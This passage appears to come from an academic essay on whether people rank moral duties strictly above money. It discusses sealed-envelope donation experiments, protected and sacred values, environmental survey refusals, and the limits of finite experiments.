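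Someone who mixes the two motives can respond. Suppose her utility is the number of francs she keeps plus 4√d for deciding to give d. She gets the second part even if the researchers shred her envelope, just as a citizen who votes from duty gets her payoff even if her vote changes nothing. She therefore maximises

q × (20 − d) + 4√d

which gives d = 4/q². If the researchers are certain to open the envelope, she gives 4 francs, but if there is only an even chance, she gives 16. The duty counts in full while the expected cost of meeting it has halved.

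Chen and Schonger prove that this argument requires only that people have a complete and transitive ranking and respect stochastic dominance, the test that Tarsney used to derive a threshold of risk. It therefore applies even when people violate expected-utility theory, as they often do in Allais's lotteries. If the argument depended on that theory, a change in donations might show only that participants were violating it. Suppose a participant prefers the outcome of giving 5 francs to the outcome of giving 8. At any q, writing 5 gives her a chance q of the outcome she prefers, and otherwise the same outcome as writing 8. She should write 5 even if she greatly exaggerates small probabilities. The proof doesn't assume continuity, so it also covers people who rank some outcomes strictly above others.

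The researchers ran the experiment in Zurich with 264 people aged 18 to 30. Most had 20 francs to divide between themselves and Doctors Without Borders, but those in one session had 10. The chance that the researchers would open an envelope was either 15 in 16 or 3 in 16. Shredding destroyed the decisions in the unopened envelopes, leaving data from only 71. On average, people gave 25% of their money when the researchers would probably open the envelope and 38% when they probably wouldn't. With so few envelopes, this difference was significant only at the 10% level, although a test comparing medians was significant at the 5% level.

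In a larger online experiment, 902 participants each divided 50 cents between themselves and the Red Cross. They gave an average of 18% when their decision was certain to count and 27% when it had only a 1% chance of counting. The researchers saw every decision in this version, so some participants may have wanted to impress them.

The two experiments together give fairly good evidence that some people mix duty with outcomes. If everyone cared only about outcomes, or if everyone ranked a duty to give strictly first, donations should not have changed. But each person faced only one probability, so we can't tell who would have given a different amount at another probability. The averages could include some people with strict rankings and others with no sense of duty.

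A person could also have a strict norm and still respond. She might always give at least one franc, whatever the stakes, but treat any generosity beyond that as an ordinary preference. Conversely, someone who never responds need not have a strict ranking. Suppose each franc she gives short of 10 lowers her utility by 2 units, and each franc she keeps raises it by 1. She gives 10 francs at every probability, although a 2-to-1 weight on duty is hardly steep.

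### Other reasons to write a larger number

Chen and Schonger also considered a participant who wants the charity to get a certain amount on average, say 4 francs. If the charity gets nothing when the researchers shred her envelope, she should write a larger donation when they are less likely to open it. If the charity gets the full 20 francs when they shred it, she should write a smaller one. The researchers tested both versions. As the chance of opening fell, donations rose from 28% to 40% in one and from 20% to 34% in the other.

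People took about as long to decide when their decision would probably be shredded as when it was more likely to be carried out. If they hadn't bothered to think about decisions that probably wouldn't count, and had fallen back on a rule of thumb such as giving half, they should have decided those faster.

Self-image is harder to exclude as a motive. A participant can feel generous at little expected cost by writing down a large donation on a sheet that will probably be shredded. Shredding stops everyone else from learning what she wrote, but she still knows. To remove this motive, the researchers would have to make her forget her choice, as the pill made the clerk forget her false entry. Bénabou and colleagues mention models in which people who care only about consequences behave as if some values were sacred, because they treat their own acts as evidence of what kind of person they are.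 A participant like that would give more when giving was unlikely to cost her anything, just as a dutiful one would.

### People who say there is no price

Psychologists study the strongest claims about norms under the names "protected values" and "sacred values". Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca coined "protected values" in 1997 for values that people say they will not trade, especially for money. A value is sacred if people treat it as infinitely or transcendentally important. *Omission and Compromise*, a paper on political groups in Italy, describes this importance as ruling out comparisons and exchanges.

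Baron and Spranca also found that people with protected values tend to ignore quantity. Such a person may say that destroying one species is just as bad as destroying a hundred. This doesn't fit a strict ranking, in which more violations are worse than fewer. It is closer to assigning minus infinity to any violation, or to an imperative that forbids the act.

In an experiment that Philip Tetlock and his colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars either on saving a boy's life or on the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he saved the boy. When he instead had to choose between two boys' lives, they thought better of him for taking his time. The participants' norm seems to forbid weighing a life against money as well as choosing the money. Someone who merely ranks lives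 strictly above money has no objection to the comparison, since she knows she will choose the life.

People don't always hold to these values under questioning. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Sarah Leshner reported that many people who called a value absolute would accept a trade if the harm was small or improbable enough compared with the benefit. Asking them to think of counterexamples also weakened their claims. Baron and Leshner concluded that people often call a value absolute without thinking about exceptions.

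A person who accepts a small risk of harm may still have a strict ranking, because some versions of strict ranking let people ignore very small risks. Accepting a small but certain harm is much harder to reconcile with a strict ranking. Suppose a person says that no benefit could justify cutting down any of an ancient forest, then agrees to lose one tree in exchange for a hospital. Either she is willing to trade some of the forest for a large enough benefit, or she already ranked something else above the forest.

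In Tetlock's work on framing, some people who object to a market in human organs drop their objection when they hear that it would save lives. They may be willing to give up the norm against selling organs for a large enough benefit, or they may rank saving lives just as highly as that norm. To test whether people would give up a norm for money, an experimenter has to keep other sacred values out of the offer.

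In environmental surveys, economists ask people how much they would pay to protect a species or a wetland, or how much compensation they would accept for losing it. Some respondents refuse to name a sum. Clive Spash and Nick Hanley, who surveyed people about biodiversity in the 1990s, argued that many who refuse do so because they rank nature strictly above money.

But a refusal can also be a protest against the survey. A respondent may think the polluter should pay, or may not trust the government to spend the money properly. The two kinds of question help separate these explanations. Someone who ranks wetlands strictly above money should refuse any compensation for losing one and be willing to pay everything she has to save one. A respondent who refuses compensation but offers to pay nothing does not fit that ranking. She may instead hold a norm about buying and selling, that nobody should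 have to buy what ought to be protected anyway.

People also give up nothing by answering a survey. The sealed-envelope experiments suggest that people give more weight to duty when a decision probably won't take effect, and an answer to a hypothetical question certainly won't. There is some evidence against this concern from one of the six decisions that Bénabou and colleagues studied. People chose whether to cancel a donation that would save one tuberculosis patient, on average, in order to save three others. About 25% refused to cancel it, both when the choice was hypothetical and when real treatment depended on it. But each real decision had only a 10% chance of taking effect, so people may have treated it as nearly hypothetical.

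### What a finite experiment can find

Suppose researchers could offer a participant much larger sums, up to $10,000, to falsify a record or to take a risk of doing so, and the smallest risk is 1%. She understands every offer and refuses them all. A strict ranking predicts all her refusals, but by the earlier condition for refusing, so does any price above $1 million for a false entry. A larger top offer would raise that figure. Every experiment has a largest offer and a smallest risk, so when a participant refuses every offer, some steep weighting always predicts the same refusals.

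Evidence for a steep weighting is easier to find. If the participant refuses $9,000 for a certain false entry and accepts $10,000, her price lies between the two. One such acceptance seems to rule out a strict ranking, as long as she understood the offer, thought the entry broke her norm and didn't just give in to temptation. Researchers could repeat the offer on another day or ask whether she regrets accepting, but her answer would only add to the evidence about her values.

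Studying how people decide, as well as what they choose, might get around the problem. *The price of your soul*, a 2012 brain-imaging paper, contrasts two ways of handling a sacred value. A person might apply a rule about right and wrong whatever the outcome, or she might weigh costs and benefits and find that the value always outweighs everything else. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* reports on brain scans of supporters of Lashkar-et-Taiba, a militant group associated with Al Qaeda. A region involved in deliberate control was less active when they made decisions about sacred values than about other values. The researchers consider this consistent with relying less on costs and benefits.

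This may show that people don't do a calculation each time, but someone with a steep weighting doesn't need to either. If the clerk's price for a false entry is $1 million and nobody has ever offered her more than $500, she has no reason to recalculate for each new offer. Hoeft et al. (2025) similarly suggest that legal norms may simplify a decision at low stakes rather than add another consideration. The clerk could refuse small bribes by habit for her whole career and start to calculate only if someone offered her $2 million.
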